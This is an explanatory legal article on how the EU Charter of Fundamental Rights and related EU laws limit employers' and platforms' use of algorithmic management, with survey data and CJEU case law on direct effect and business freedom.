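# Limits the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets on management by algorithm

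## Management by software and the rights it touches

Algorithmic management is the use of software to carry out or support tasks that managers used to do, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work, and paying and dismissing workers. It was first widely adopted by digital labour platforms, which are companies that use an app or website to organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request. Employers in warehousing, retail, manufacturing and health care now use it too. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union has been binding since 2009 and has the same legal rank as the EU treaties. It limits how platforms and employers may use algorithmic management, largely through more detailed laws that put the Charter's rights into practice.

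Much of the software used for algorithmic management is simpler than artificial intelligence (AI). *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes software that "may include" AI. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, has a web page titled *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, which defines the practice as the use of computer-programmed procedures to coordinate labour in an organisation. That definition does not mention AI. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's research service, starts from a narrower definition, the use of AI to automate managerial functions partly or fully, but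 adds that many of the algorithms in use involve no advanced learning.

The choice of definition has legal consequences. Suppose a program removes a courier from the next day's shifts after three late deliveries. It applies one fixed rule, so it probably falls outside the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The broad definition is better for questions about rights, because the courier loses the shifts however simple the program is.

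### What the software does

The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution asking the Commission for new legislation, lists uses of algorithmic management from recruitment to dismissal. Recruitment software scores or sorts applications against preset criteria, and a low score can end an application before anyone reads it.

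Once someone has the job, software may allocate their tasks. For example, an app offers a delivery to a courier, or a warehouse system sends a picker to a particular shelf. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), an article from the EU agency for living and working conditions, describes the same practice in desk work, on platforms that coordinate and control software developers and online teachers. Scheduling software decides when people work by matching staff to expected demand. De Micheli and colleagues note that precise matching can break paid time into short, scattered units with unpaid waiting in between.

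De Micheli and colleagues report that in the four EU countries the OECD surveyed (France, Germany, Italy and Spain), 44% of firms use monitoring software to track working time and 40% use it to track the completion of tasks. Far fewer track the speed of work (15%), workers' location (12%), the content or tone of conversations and emails (6%) or fatigue (5%).

Evaluation turns such records into a target, a rating or a place on a leaderboard. Pay can depend directly on the result. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) uses the ride-hailing company Uber as the standard example. Uber's pricing, task assignment and scoring systems adjust both the distribution of work and drivers' pay in real time. Discipline may be a warning, but it may also be a lower ranking or fewer offers of work, without anyone having to call it a sanction. The final step is dismissal or, on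 a platform, the closing of a worker's account.

In practice these functions overlap. The log used to monitor a driver also feeds the driver's rating, which may determine which jobs the driver sees the next morning. An employer can manage this way without buying a product called algorithmic management. The Parliament observes in its resolution that it often comes as part of older software already in use, and De Micheli and colleagues add that managers can exert strong control through an ordinary messaging app such as WhatsApp.

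### Who takes the decision

Management software varies in how much it decides without a person. At the lowest degree of autonomy, it recommends a rota, a shortlist or a rating, and nothing happens until a manager approves. At an intermediate degree, it decides unless someone objects. For example, a rota takes effect on Friday evening if no manager has changed it. At the highest degree, it decides alone, and a person gets involved only after a complaint, if at all.

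De Micheli and colleagues also distinguish three levels, but divide them differently. Their "AI-assisted" management covers dashboards that inform a manager, and their "AI-augmented" management covers proposals that a manager must approve, so in both cases the system only recommends. Their "AI-automated" management, with little or no human intervention, includes both systems that act unless someone objects and systems that act alone. These two are worth keeping apart, because a right to object helps only if a person knows about the decision, has time to look at it and has somewhere to take the objection. Eurofound's *A new world of work* presents first findings from a large 2024 survey of workers, in which 26% of respondents said that a computer program decides some elements of their work. Only just over half of that group knew of a clear procedure for raising a disagreement with an automated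 decision.

Companies describe their systems as advisory. *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports on a Flash Eurobarometer, one of the EU's quick opinion polls, from October 2026. In the poll, 90% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. De Micheli and colleagues likewise conclude that most current systems assist managers or work under their supervision. The companies' answers deserve some caution, since a company whose managers approve every recommendation unread could truthfully say the same. How much a person must do before a decision counts as human is a legal question under EU data protection law.

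### How common it is

The best source on workers' own experience is the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. Its interviewers spoke face to face with more than 36,600 people in 35 countries, according to Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026). Politicians cite the survey's findings, which appear in the European Parliament's resolution, that a computer program monitors the performance of 26.5% of workers in the EU and allocates tasks to 27.4%.

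Eurofound, which ran the survey, publishes lower numbers. Its first findings put monitoring at 17% of workers, task allocation at 16% and automated scheduling at 10%. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which leaves out the self-employed, puts them at 19%, 18% and 10% of employees. The first findings count only people who answered "to a large extent" or "to some extent". Including weaker answers would raise the figures, which may explain the gap. De Micheli and colleagues, also using the 2024 survey, find that algorithmic management influences the work of 42.3% of workers in some way. The figures also vary widely between industries. In financial services, 35% of workers report automated monitoring to a large or some extent, about double the share in the workforce as a whole.

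Employers report a different picture. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States about 15 uses of software: four for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them. In the four European countries, 79% of firms had at least one such tool, compared with 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan. Among the European firms, 69% had a tool for instruction, 67% had one for monitoring and 35% had one for evaluation. Across all six countries, more firms let software reward good performance (23%) than let it punish poor performance (14%). The 15 uses do not include hiring or dismissal by name, and Eurofound's three questions also leave them out, so the decisions that matter most to a person's livelihood are among the least measured.

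The Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026 found that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies use "AI and algorithmic management", and a further 21% plan to. That figure is a poor measure of management by algorithm, because it combines AI with algorithmic management and the most common use was customer service. The survey put performance monitoring at 36%. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives this as a share of the companies that already use such systems, which would mean that only about 15% of all the companies surveyed monitor performance with them.

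The Parliament's resolution puts the share of EU companies with at least one form of algorithmic management between 25% and 80%. The newspaper article *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) reports both the one-in-four figure and the OECD's eight in ten. De Micheli and colleagues also analyse a 2024 survey of workplaces by the EU's agency for safety and health at work, in which the figure was lower, at 14.5%.

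Most of the spread comes from what each survey counts. The OECD counts a firm as an adopter if it uses at least one of 15 tools, including software that collects data about workers without processing it, so an electronic time sheet could be enough. The safety agency asked more narrowly about "machines, systems or computers" used for particular purposes. The choice of countries explains very little, since the same four countries score between 7.7% (Italy) and 19.9% (France) in the safety agency's survey. Germany scores 16.5% there and 78% in the OECD's. Firm size explains some of the difference, because large companies use these systems more than twice as often as the smallest ones, which the OECD left out.

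Shares of companies and shares of workers also measure different things. A large employer counts as one company however many people its software monitors, and a company that has adopted a tool may use it in only one department. Workers cannot report software they do not know about, and according to the Parliament's resolution, fewer than half of people in work say their employer informed them about the use of digital technologies. The Working Conditions Survey's range of roughly a sixth to a quarter of workers is still a better guide than the OECD's 79% of firms to how many people a rule on monitoring would reach.

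Managers who use these tools like them but have reservations. In the OECD's survey, 60% said the software improved the quality of their decisions by giving them more information, speed and freedom to decide. Yet nearly two-thirds reported at least one problem. Some 28% said it was unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision, 27% could not follow the logic of the system's decisions or recommendations, and 27% said workers' physical and mental health was inadequately protected. Only about 10% mentioned bias and discrimination, although in Europe and Japan more managers thought the tools leave bias unchanged or increase it than thought they reduce it. Nearly 90% said their firm had at least one safeguard, most often written guidelines. The OECD leaves the question of how well these safeguards work to further research. In the Eurobarometer, 49% of companies said they do not trust AI or automated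 systems with decisions about staff.

### The Charter's articles and the laws that apply them

Managers' worries about accountability, opaque reasoning and health are also worries about rights. The Charter has no article on algorithms, but it sets out general rights, and software affects them whenever it takes over a decision that already affected them when a manager made it. Workers can invoke only some of the Charter's articles in court against a private employer.

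Article 7 protects private and family life, and Article 8 protects personal data. Article 12 covers freedom of association, including the right to form and join trade unions, and Article 28 covers collective bargaining and strikes. Article 21 prohibits discrimination, and Article 23 requires equality between women and men, including in pay. Article 30 protects workers against unjustified dismissal. Article 31 gives every worker a right to working conditions that respect health, safety and dignity, and to limits on working hours. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a court for violations of rights under EU law.

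| Function | Articles most directly touched | Point of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 8, 21, 23 | Screening uses applicants' data, and criteria drawn from past hiring can put women or minorities at a disadvantage |
| Task allocation | 21, 31 | The system settles who gets work, and how heavy or dangerous it is |
| Scheduling | 7, 31 | Rotas fix hours and rest, and with them the time left for family |
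| Monitoring | 7, 8, 12, 28 | Tracking can reach private messages and expose union organising |
| Evaluation | 8, 21, 31 | Scores rest on personal data, can carry bias and raise the pressure of work |
| Pay | 21, 23, 28, 31 | A formula can pay groups unequally, and it settles a matter that unions usually bargain over |
| Discipline | 12, 31, 47 | A penalty can fall on union activity, and the worker needs a way to contest it |
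| Dismissal | 21, 30, 47 | The employer needs a justification that a court can examine |

Of these rights, trade union rights have the least obvious link to monitoring, but EU lawmakers have already legislated on it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, bars digital labour platforms from using their automated systems to process personal data in order to predict whether people will exercise fundamental rights such as association or collective bargaining. A platform could use a record of who talks to whom, and when, to help make such predictions.

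Articles 27 and 16 do not belong to any single row. Article 27 gives workers or their representatives a right to information and consultation within the company. It matters for every function, above all when an employer is about to introduce a system. Article 16 protects the employer by recognising the freedom to conduct a business, which includes choosing how to organise work and with what tools. The preamble of the Platform Work Directive names Article 16 alongside Articles 8, 12, 21, 27 and 31. The Parliament's 2025 resolution singles out Articles 7, 8 and 31, all of which protect workers.

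Several of these articles, Articles 27 and 30 among them, refer to EU and national law for their detailed content, so much depends on legislation. Four EU laws do most of the work:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 governs the use of personal data, workers' data included, and restricts decisions that a machine takes entirely by itself.
- The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives people who work through digital labour platforms specific safeguards on data, human oversight and the review of automated decisions.
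- The AI Act of 2024 classes certain AI systems used in employment as high-risk and imposes duties such as transparency and human oversight on them.
- Directive 2002/14/EC, from 2002, sets a general framework for informing and consulting employees' representatives about decisions that affect the organisation of work.

The four overlap but leave gaps. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that the AI Act does not cover software outside its definition of AI, and that the Platform Work Directive covers only platform work. They also argue that an employer can comply with every data protection rule and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair shifts, because the GDPR governs how data is handled and was not designed to protect working conditions.

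## How the Charter binds a private employer

Where no specific law forbids an unfair rota or target, a worker may want to rely on the Charter itself. Article 51(1) addresses the Charter to the EU's institutions, and to the member states only when they implement EU law, but does not mention companies. A worker with a complaint about a private employer's software therefore has to show that EU law governs the matter, and then find a legal basis for applying the Charter to the employer.

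### Where EU law is in play

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on the Charter's meaning, drew the boundary in a 2019 case about holidays in Finland. The EU's Working Time Directive gives every worker at least four weeks of paid leave a year. A directive is an EU law that sets a result each member state must achieve through its own legislation. Finnish collective agreements gave some workers more than four weeks, and two unions argued that employees who fell ill should be able to postpone all the leave days they lost, including the extra ones.

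The Court disagreed, for reasons set out in *CJEU Joined Cases C-609/17 and C-610/17 / Judgment*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). A national rule does not come under the Charter merely because it falls in an area where the EU has powers. EU law must govern the particular aspect in dispute and place a specific obligation on the state. The directive requires only four weeks, so the Charter did not protect the extra days.

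Many management decisions pass this test. EU legislation covers maximum hours, rest, minimum leave, health and safety, the treatment of fixed-term staff and consultation on major changes to the organisation of work. It also prohibits discrimination in hiring and promotion on grounds such as sex, age or religion. Decisions on individual dismissal and pay mostly fail the test, because no directive sets general conditions for dismissing an individual employee and the EU treaties exclude pay from the EU's general power to set minimum labour standards. In November 2025 the CJEU partly annulled the Minimum Wage Directive after Denmark argued that the EU lacked the power to adopt it (Costamagna and Grossio, 2026, *Fundamental Rights and the Horizontal Enforcement of the EU Labour Legislation*).

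Software that manages workers nearly always uses personal data, so the GDPR applies. The Finnish ruling suggests that the Charter then applies only to the aspects that the GDPR governs. Suppose a program calculates a warehouse worker's bonus from the number of parcels scanned. EU law governs how the company collects and uses the scans, but probably not whether the bonus is too small, unless the formula puts, say, women at a disadvantage.

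### Legislation, interpretation and direct effect

Where EU law applies, a Charter right can bind a private employer through legislation, through the interpretation of national law, or through direct effect between private parties. Direct effect means a worker can rely on the right in court without further legislation.

The Charter reaches private employers most simply through legislation. The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, which bind companies directly. A directive binds them through the national statute that implements it. In both cases the worker relies on ordinary legislation, which courts interpret in light of the Charter.

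This route fails when a state has not put a directive into national law or has done so badly. In a press release on one such case, the CJEU (2018) explained that a directive cannot in itself create obligations for a private party, however clear and precise its wording. Workers can rely on a sufficiently precise directive against the state, including when the state is their employer. A nurse in a public hospital may therefore win a claim that a nurse in a private hospital with the same rota software would lose. The problem is current for digital labour platforms because the deadline for putting the Platform Work Directive into national law passed on 2 December 2026.

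A court can often resolve a conflict between a national statute and a directive by interpretation. It must consider the whole of national law and interpret it, as far as possible, to achieve the result the directive requires. But it does not have to give a statute a meaning that the words cannot support. If the statute plainly contradicts EU law, the worker needs a Charter right with direct effect. The court then disapplies the national rule, deciding the case as if the rule did not exist.

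The Charter also distinguishes rights from principles. Article 52(5) leaves principles for legislatures and governments to implement, and courts may use them only to interpret the resulting measures or review their legality. The Charter does not classify each article as a right or a principle, so the status of several social provisions is open to argument. The CJEU has largely avoided that argument by asking whether an article is "sufficient in itself" to give a person a usable right.

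### Consultation: the AMS case

The Court first asked that question about a workers' right in *Association de médiation sociale* (C-176/12, "AMS"). AMS was a private association in Marseille that trained people who had trouble finding work. EU Law Radar's *Case C-176/12, Association de médiation sociale* gives the facts and the text of the judgment. More than 100 people worked for the association, but French law left apprentices and people on several kinds of assisted contract out of the headcount. That left fewer than 11 employees, too few to require elected staff representatives or the works council that French law required from 50. A trade union, the CGT, still appointed a representative there in June 2010, and AMS went to court to undo the appointment.

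In January 2014, the CJEU agreed with the union that the French headcount rule broke Directive 2002/14/EC on informing and consulting employees. The Court found the directive precise enough to be used against the state, but AMS was a private body, and France's highest civil court saw no way to read the French statute in line with the directive. The union's remaining basis was Article 27 of the Charter, which guarantees information and consultation "in the cases and under the conditions provided for by" EU and national law. The Court concluded from this wording that Article 27 needs other legislation to give it full effect, so the union could not use it to set aside the French rule.

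Combining Article 27 with the directive did not help either. The Court reasoned that if an article confers no usable right by itself, combining it with a directive does not create one. The remaining remedy was to claim compensation from the French state.

Advocate General Cruz Villalón, whose advice to the Court was not binding, had proposed the opposite result. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-176/12 / Opinion*, he argued that the directive gave Article 27 specific and direct expression, and that Article 52(5) therefore allowed the French court to set the headcount rule aside. His solution would have let workers use the Charter's principles against private employers, provided that a directive had spelled out those principles.

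### Discrimination and paid leave: Egenberger, Bauer and Max-Planck

Rossi (2019), a judge at the CJEU, pointed out that AMS left open what happens with Charter articles that do not refer to national law. The court answered that question in *Egenberger* (C-414/16) in April 2018. Vera Egenberger had applied for a job with the Diakonie, an organisation of the Protestant Church in Germany, which rejected her because she belonged to no denomination. A provision of the German equality statute let religious employers require religious membership for any job if their own view of themselves called for it. The EU's equality directive permits such a requirement only if the nature or context of the job justifies it.

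In the passages collected in FRA's *CJEU Case C-414/16 / Judgment*, the CJEU held that Article 21's ban on religious discrimination is sufficient in itself for one private party to rely on it against another. It said the same of the right to effective judicial protection in Article 47. The German courts therefore had to disapply the national statute if they could not read it in line with the directive. The Court added that a private defendant may also have fundamental rights, which a judge may have to weigh against the claimant's. The judge must then take account of the balance lawmakers struck in the directive, but the claimant can still rely on the Charter.

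The Diakonie later won before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which found in September 2025 that the labour judges had given too little weight to the church's right of self-determination. But the court accepted their use of Article 21 to disapply the German rule, as Verfassungsblog's *Double-Layered Horizontal Effect* (2026) explains.

On 6 November 2018 the CJEU extended direct effect to a social right, the right to paid annual leave in Article 31(2). *Bauer* (C-569/16 and C-570/16) joined the claims of two German widows whose husbands had died before taking all their paid leave. One husband had worked for the city of Wuppertal and the other for a private business, and German law gave the heirs no payment for the unused leave. According to a journal's report of that day's judgments, *ECJ 6 November 2018, case C-684/16 (Max-Planck-Gesellschaft), Paid leave* (2018), the directive and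 the Charter both bound the public employer, while the private employer owed the money under the Charter alone.

*Max-Planck* (C-684/16) is closer to what happens when software administers leave. Tetsuji Shimizu had left a private research organisation without taking all his leave, and under German law a worker who had not applied for leave in time lost it. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-684/16 / Judgement*, the CJEU held that leave cannot lapse automatically. A court must first check whether the employer really enabled the worker to take it, in particular by giving enough information. The employer must prove that it showed "all due diligence". It does not have to force workers to take leave, and a worker who knowingly declines leave can lose it.

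The Court gave several reasons for binding a private employer. Article 31(2) gives "every worker" the right to paid leave, in mandatory terms. The right exists without further legislation, which is needed only for details such as the exact number of days. A worker's right to paid leave by its nature implies an employer's duty to grant it. Article 51(1) names the public bodies to which the Charter applies but does not deal with private parties, so the Court refused to read it as excluding them.

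Two advocates general had resisted this conclusion in earlier cases. According to Costamagna and Grossio, Verica Trstenjak relied on the wording of Article 51(1), while Michal Bobek thought that bills of rights are too abstract to impose duties on individuals without legislation, and that using them in this way invites "extreme forms of judicial creativity". In 2016 Denmark's Supreme Court refused to apply an unwritten EU principle against age discrimination in a dispute between private parties, and added that Danish law had not made Charter rights directly applicable either. A Danish worker may therefore be unable in practice to rely directly on the Charter against a private employer, whatever the CJEU has decided.

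Officially, a Charter right has direct effect between private parties if it is "mandatory" and "unconditional". Costamagna and Grossio argue that only the second requirement has ever decided a case, and that the Court applies it by checking whether the article refers to conditions in EU or national law. Critics object that the Charter's drafters could not have foreseen how much would depend on such a reference. In 2021 Advocate General Szpunar proposed a more flexible test, based on whether other laws create the right or merely regulate its exercise. The Court did not take up the proposal, and Costamagna and Grossio find the distinction too elusive. The existing test is crude, but an employer can use it to work out in advance which rights a worker could invoke.

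### What is still unsettled

Applied to the articles most relevant to algorithmic management, the test gives this picture:

| Article | Right | Refers to national law? | CJEU on direct effect against private employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Non-discrimination | No | Yes |
| 31(2) | Paid annual leave | No | Yes |
| 47 | Effective remedy | No | Yes |
| 27 | Information and consultation | Yes | No |
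| 31(1) | Healthy, safe and dignified conditions | No | Undecided |
| 8 | Protection of personal data | No | Undecided |
| 30 | Protection against unjustified dismissal | Yes | Undecided |

Article 31(2) also covers maximum working hours and daily and weekly rest. The Court's reasoning about leave seems to extend to these rights, which matters for scheduling software.

The most consequential open question is whether Article 31(1) has direct effect. Costamagna and Grossio treat all of Article 31 as having it, although the CJEU's rulings concern only paid leave. If they are right, some duties in the Platform Work Directive could bind a platform even in a country that has failed to implement the directive. Their example is the duty to tell workers about automated monitoring and decision-making systems, which they regard as giving effect to Article 31. Such a claim needs a close link between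 the directive's rule and the Charter right. The CJEU has accepted such a link for the EU's main health and safety directive, which, according to FRA's *CJEU Case C-678/23 / Judgment*, "reflects and specifies" the right in Article 31(1).

An employer could reply that "dignity" is far vaguer than four weeks of leave and does not specify what an employer must do. That reply is weak where a directive contains a precise rule, because in *Bauer* the Court used the Working Time Directive to fill in the details of the Charter right. It is much stronger against a claim that a particular picking rate is undignified, because no directive sets a numerical limit.

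Article 30, on unjustified dismissal, looks less promising for workers because, like Article 27, it refers to EU and national law. Costamagna and Grossio conclude from such wording that it lacks direct effect. A dismissed worker may do better with Article 47. In *K.L.* (C-715/20), decided in February 2024, a Polish employer had dismissed a fixed-term worker without giving reasons, which Polish law required only for permanent staff. The CJEU held that the lack of reasons deprived the worker of information needed to judge whether to sue, and that the national court must disapply the Polish rule if necessary.

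The same reasoning could apply to opaque software. Costamagna and Grossio suggest that workers' representatives might use Article 47 to enforce a platform's duty to inform them about its automated systems, because the representatives cannot tell whether the systems are lawful without that information. They add that it is too early to know whether *K.L.* will remain an isolated ruling. They think Article 47 cannot replace Article 30, because Article 47 protects access to a court and does not determine whether a dismissal was lawful.

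Whether Article 8 binds private employers directly matters less in practice, because the GDPR already does. In a May 2026 comment under the Verfassungsblog article, the legal scholar Christa Tobler argued that the CJEU's 2025 ruling in *Kinsa* adds Articles 7 (private life) and 24 (children's rights) to the Charter articles with direct effect. *Kinsa* was a dispute with public authorities, but the Court cited *Egenberger*, a case between private parties. That citation is a hint that workers might one day invoke Article 7 against a private employer, but the ruling does not decide the point.

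### When a limit on a right is allowed

Showing that a Charter right applies does not settle a case, because most rights allow limits. Article 52(1) sets out the proportionality test for them. Imagine a national law that lets shops refuse leave in December. A court would ask:

1. Does the limit have a basis in law? Here a statute provides one. A setting in a company's scheduling software would not be enough by itself.
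2. Does it respect the essence of the right? It does if staff can still take their four weeks in other months.
3. Does it serve a legitimate aim? The aim must be an objective of general interest that the EU recognises, or the protection of other people's rights. The employer's freedom to conduct a business can count here.
4. Is it suitable and necessary, and is the burden on the worker in proportion to the benefit? A ban covering the whole of December is hard to defend if the rush lasts one week.

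The "essence" is the core of a right, which no aim can justify taking away. A measure that violates the essence therefore fails without any weighing of its benefits. In *Max-Planck* the CJEU tied this idea to the rule that workers cannot lose leave they were unable to take. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (C-293/12) the Court found that mass storage of records about who had contacted whom, without the content of the messages, was a serious interference with the right to private life but left its essence intact. In *Schrems* (C-362/14) it held that giving public authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of that right.

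Under Article 52(3), a Charter right that corresponds to a right in the European Convention on Human Rights has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may give more protection. Article 7 of the Charter corresponds to Article 8 of the Convention, so the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu* ruling on the monitoring of an employee's messages helps define what Article 7 requires. The right to paid leave has no counterpart in the Convention. In *Max-Planck*, the CJEU traced it to other sources, including the European Social Charter, a separate treaty that Article 52(3) does not cover.

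### An example: refused leave and missing consultation

Marta, an invented worker, packs parcels for a private company with 60 staff. She is entitled to 25 days of leave, made up of the EU minimum of 20 and five more under a collective agreement. Scheduling software forecasts demand and rejects every leave request she makes during the year. On 31 December it deletes her balance, because under national law unused leave always lapses. The company installed the software without consulting anyone. National law excludes its 15 apprentices from the headcount, so it officially has 45 employees, below the threshold of 50 for consultation.

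Marta's complaint about leave can rest on the Charter itself. The Working Time Directive brings her 20 days under EU law, but she cannot use the directive against a private company, and the judge cannot read "always lapses" to mean anything else. Article 31(2) of the Charter, however, has direct effect, so the judge disapplies the national rule and asks whether the company did enough to enable her to take her leave. The log of automatic refusals suggests that it did not. The company should not be able to rely on the fact that no manager made the decisions, because the employer has the duty to grant leave. It might justify refusing certain busy weeks, but refusing every week removes the right entirely. Marta keeps her 20 days, or is paid for them if she has left the job. The Charter does not protect the other five days, which depend on national law and the collective agreement.

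The complaint about consultation also falls under EU law, and the headcount rule breaches Directive 2002/14/EC, as the French rule did in AMS. Again, the directive cannot bind a private company, and the judge finds that the national rule cannot be interpreted to comply with it. But the Charter right here is Article 27, which lacks direct effect, so the national rule still applies, and under it the company has no duty to consult. Article 47 is unlikely to help, because the lack of consultation did not prevent Marta from going to court. She and her colleagues could seek compensation from the state for its faulty legislation, but they would have to prove a loss, and the loss from a missed consultation is hard to quantify.

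## The employer's freedom to conduct a business

Employers can invoke their own Charter right, the freedom to conduct a business, against rules on management software. Article 16 recognises this freedom only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". A company usually invokes it to ask a court to annul a law or read it narrowly, but can also use it to defend itself against a worker's claim. In a 2017 ruling on headscarves at work, which the blog EU Law Analysis discusses, the CJEU accepted an employer's wish to appear neutral as a legitimate aim because it related to Article 16. An employer whose software puts one group of workers at a disadvantage could try the same argument about efficiency, but would still have to show that the software was a proportionate means of achieving it.

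### What Article 16 protects

The freedom to conduct a business covers economic or commercial activity, freedom of contract and free competition. The official explanations to the Charter, which FRA's *Article 16* reproduces, trace it to CJEU judgments beginning with *Nold* in 1974. Freedom of contract includes choosing business partners and setting prices. In employment, it covers hiring people, agreeing terms with them and ending their employment.

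The leading cases concern football clips, council workers' pay and a cement works, but they can easily be applied to software by analogy. A law that forbids automatic rotas, or requires a manager to approve each one, restricts the employer's choice of how to organise work. Rules on automated hiring, pay and dismissal also affect freedom of contract. A law might affect free competition if it burdened platforms but spared rivals that manage people in the same way. Even a duty to explain a system is a restriction, and companies may resist it by citing trade secrets. An employer can easily show that such laws restrict its freedom, but a restriction is lawful if it passes the proportionality test.

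Article 16 is also easier to limit than most Charter rights. The first complete draft of the Charter, in July 2000, recognised the freedom to conduct a business without any qualification. Conservative and Christian Democratic members of the drafting convention had pressed for a separate business freedom, while Jürgen Meyer, from the German parliament, wanted it deleted or at least limited. The drafters added the reference to EU and national law on 26 September 2000, at the end of the drafting. Guy Braibant, a vice-chair, explained that it was meant to keep the freedom from being unconditional.

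The CJEU has observed that Article 16 is worded differently from the other freedoms in its part of the Charter and resembles some of the social rights. It concluded that public authorities may therefore limit business activity through "a broad range of interventions" in the public interest. The Court also says that the freedom must be seen in relation to its social function.

Article 30, on unjustified dismissal, contains the same reference to EU and national law as Article 16, but the reference weakens Article 30 more. It probably prevents a dismissed worker from relying on Article 30 against a private employer, but an employer challenging legislation under Article 16 needs only a right that is enforceable against the state or the EU legislature.

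### *Sky Österreich*: an ordinary restriction

The test normally goes as it did in the CJEU's *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), case C-283/11. Sky, a pay-television company, had bought the exclusive right to broadcast Europa League football in Austria for three seasons. The public broadcaster ORF wanted short clips for its news programmes and at first agreed to pay €700 a minute. An EU directive then limited the charge to the extra cost of giving access to the satellite signal, which here was zero. Sky said it was spending several million euros a year on the licence and production.

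The Court agreed that the directive restricted Sky's freedom, since Sky could no longer choose whether to deal with ORF or at what price. But the directive left the core of the freedom intact, because Sky could still show the matches and sell the rights to others. The aim, public access to information and a variety of media, was legitimate. Letting Sky charge a share of what it had paid for the rights would have been a milder rule, but the cost might have kept some broadcasters from using clips at all. Because the milder rule would have worked less well, the stricter one was still necessary.

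In weighing the competing interests, the Court noted that the rule was narrow. Clips could last no more than 90 seconds, could appear only in general news programmes and had to name their source. A company bidding for exclusive rights in future could offer less for them. The Court concluded that the legislature was entitled to put the public's access to information above Sky's freedom of contract.

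### *Alemo-Herron*: a right turned against labour law?

Six months later, a private employer, Parkwood Leisure, won a dispute over pay with Mark Alemo-Herron and his colleagues. They had worked for the London borough of Lewisham, and their contracts tied their pay to agreements that a national council of public employers and trade unions negotiated "from time to time". After privatisation their contracts passed to Parkwood, which had no seat on that council and refused to pay the rises the council agreed after the transfer.

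The EU's directive on transfers of businesses protects employees' terms when the employer changes, and it expressly lets member states protect employees further. The UK Supreme Court asked whether national law could hold Parkwood to the later agreements. In July 2013 the CJEU ruled that the directive prevents a member state from enforcing such a clause against a new employer that cannot take part in the negotiations, according to FRA's *Alemo-Herron and Others v Parkwood Leisure Ltd* (C-426/11). The Court reasoned that Article 16 entitles a company to assert its interests effectively in negotiating its contracts, including changes to its employees' working conditions. Parkwood could not do so, which the Court thought liable to damage the very essence of its freedom to conduct a business.

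Labour lawyers objected to almost every step of the Court's reasoning. The Court said the directive sought a "fair balance" between employees and the new employer, though the directive's text mentions no such balance and its stated purpose is to protect employees. In *Sky Österreich* the essence of the freedom was intact as long as the company could carry on its business, which Parkwood plainly could. It could have tried to renegotiate with its own staff, or allowed for future pay rises in the price it offered for the business. By finding a threat to the essence of the freedom, the Court also avoided weighing the company's loss against the workers' pay.

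EU labour directives usually set a minimum and let states give workers more protection. The critics' larger worry was that companies could use Article 16 to challenge whatever a state adds, which would make the Charter a way of lowering protection. A government that wanted stricter rules on management software than the EU requires would have to expect such a challenge.

The CJEU's 2019 ruling on Finnish holidays reduces that danger. If leave beyond the EU minimum falls outside the Charter, an employer should not be able to invoke Article 16 against a rule that only exceeds an EU minimum. This is hard to reconcile with *Alemo-Herron*. A company with owners in another member state may also have another way to invoke the Charter, as a Greek cement producer did.

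### *AGET Iraklis*: the state may intervene, but precisely

AGET Iraklis, 89% owned by the French group Lafarge, decided in March 2013 to close its plant at Chalkida, which employed 236 people. Greek unemployment was then close to 27%. Greek law required official approval for collective redundancies if the employer and the workers' representatives did not agree. The union did not accept two invitations to talks. An advisory council found the company's reasons vague and poorly supported, and the labour minister then refused approval.

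The company won in the CJEU's *AGET Iraklis* (2016), case C-201/15, but the Court accepted that a state may require approval for collective redundancies and sometimes refuse it. Because the company was foreign-owned, the case involved the EU treaties' freedom of establishment, the right to set up and run a business in another member state. Greece was restricting that freedom, so it also had to respect Article 16. The Court held that an approval system does not affect the essence of business freedom, since redundancies remain possible. The system must still strike a fair balance between that freedom and the protection of workers, for which the Court cited Article 30.

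The Greek law failed because of the three criteria it required the minister to consider: the interests of the national economy, the situation of the company and conditions in the labour market. The Court rejected the first because a purely economic aim cannot justify restricting a treaty freedom. The other two could serve to protect workers, but they were so general that no employer could tell when the minister would refuse, and no court could properly check a refusal. The economic crisis did not change the Court's conclusion.

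Later cases arguably restored the balance. The Court returned to the "social function" of business and adopted a much narrower idea of the freedom's essence. In *Asklepios* (2017), about a German hospital, it accepted a clause like the one in *Alemo-Herron* as long as national law let the new employer adjust the terms, by agreement or on its own. Giubboni (2018), in *Freedom to conduct a business and EU labour law*, disagrees that the balance was restored. He calls *AGET Iraklis* "irretrievably bourgeois" and sees it as part of a longer neoliberal trend in which labour law has to be justified in market terms.

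Gill-Pedro, in *Freedom to Conduct Business in EU Law*, frames the divide between them in terms of two ideas of freedom. Freedom can mean that nobody interferes with you, or that nobody holds arbitrary power over you. On the first view, every labour rule is a loss of freedom that the state must justify, while on the second only arbitrary rules are. Gill-Pedro thinks the wording of Article 16 and the older cases fit the second view, but that the Court has been moving towards the first. O'Connor (2024), in *Business Freedoms and Fundamental Rights in European Union Law*, argues that courts should read Article 16 together with the Charter's social rights rather than as a stand-alone economic right.

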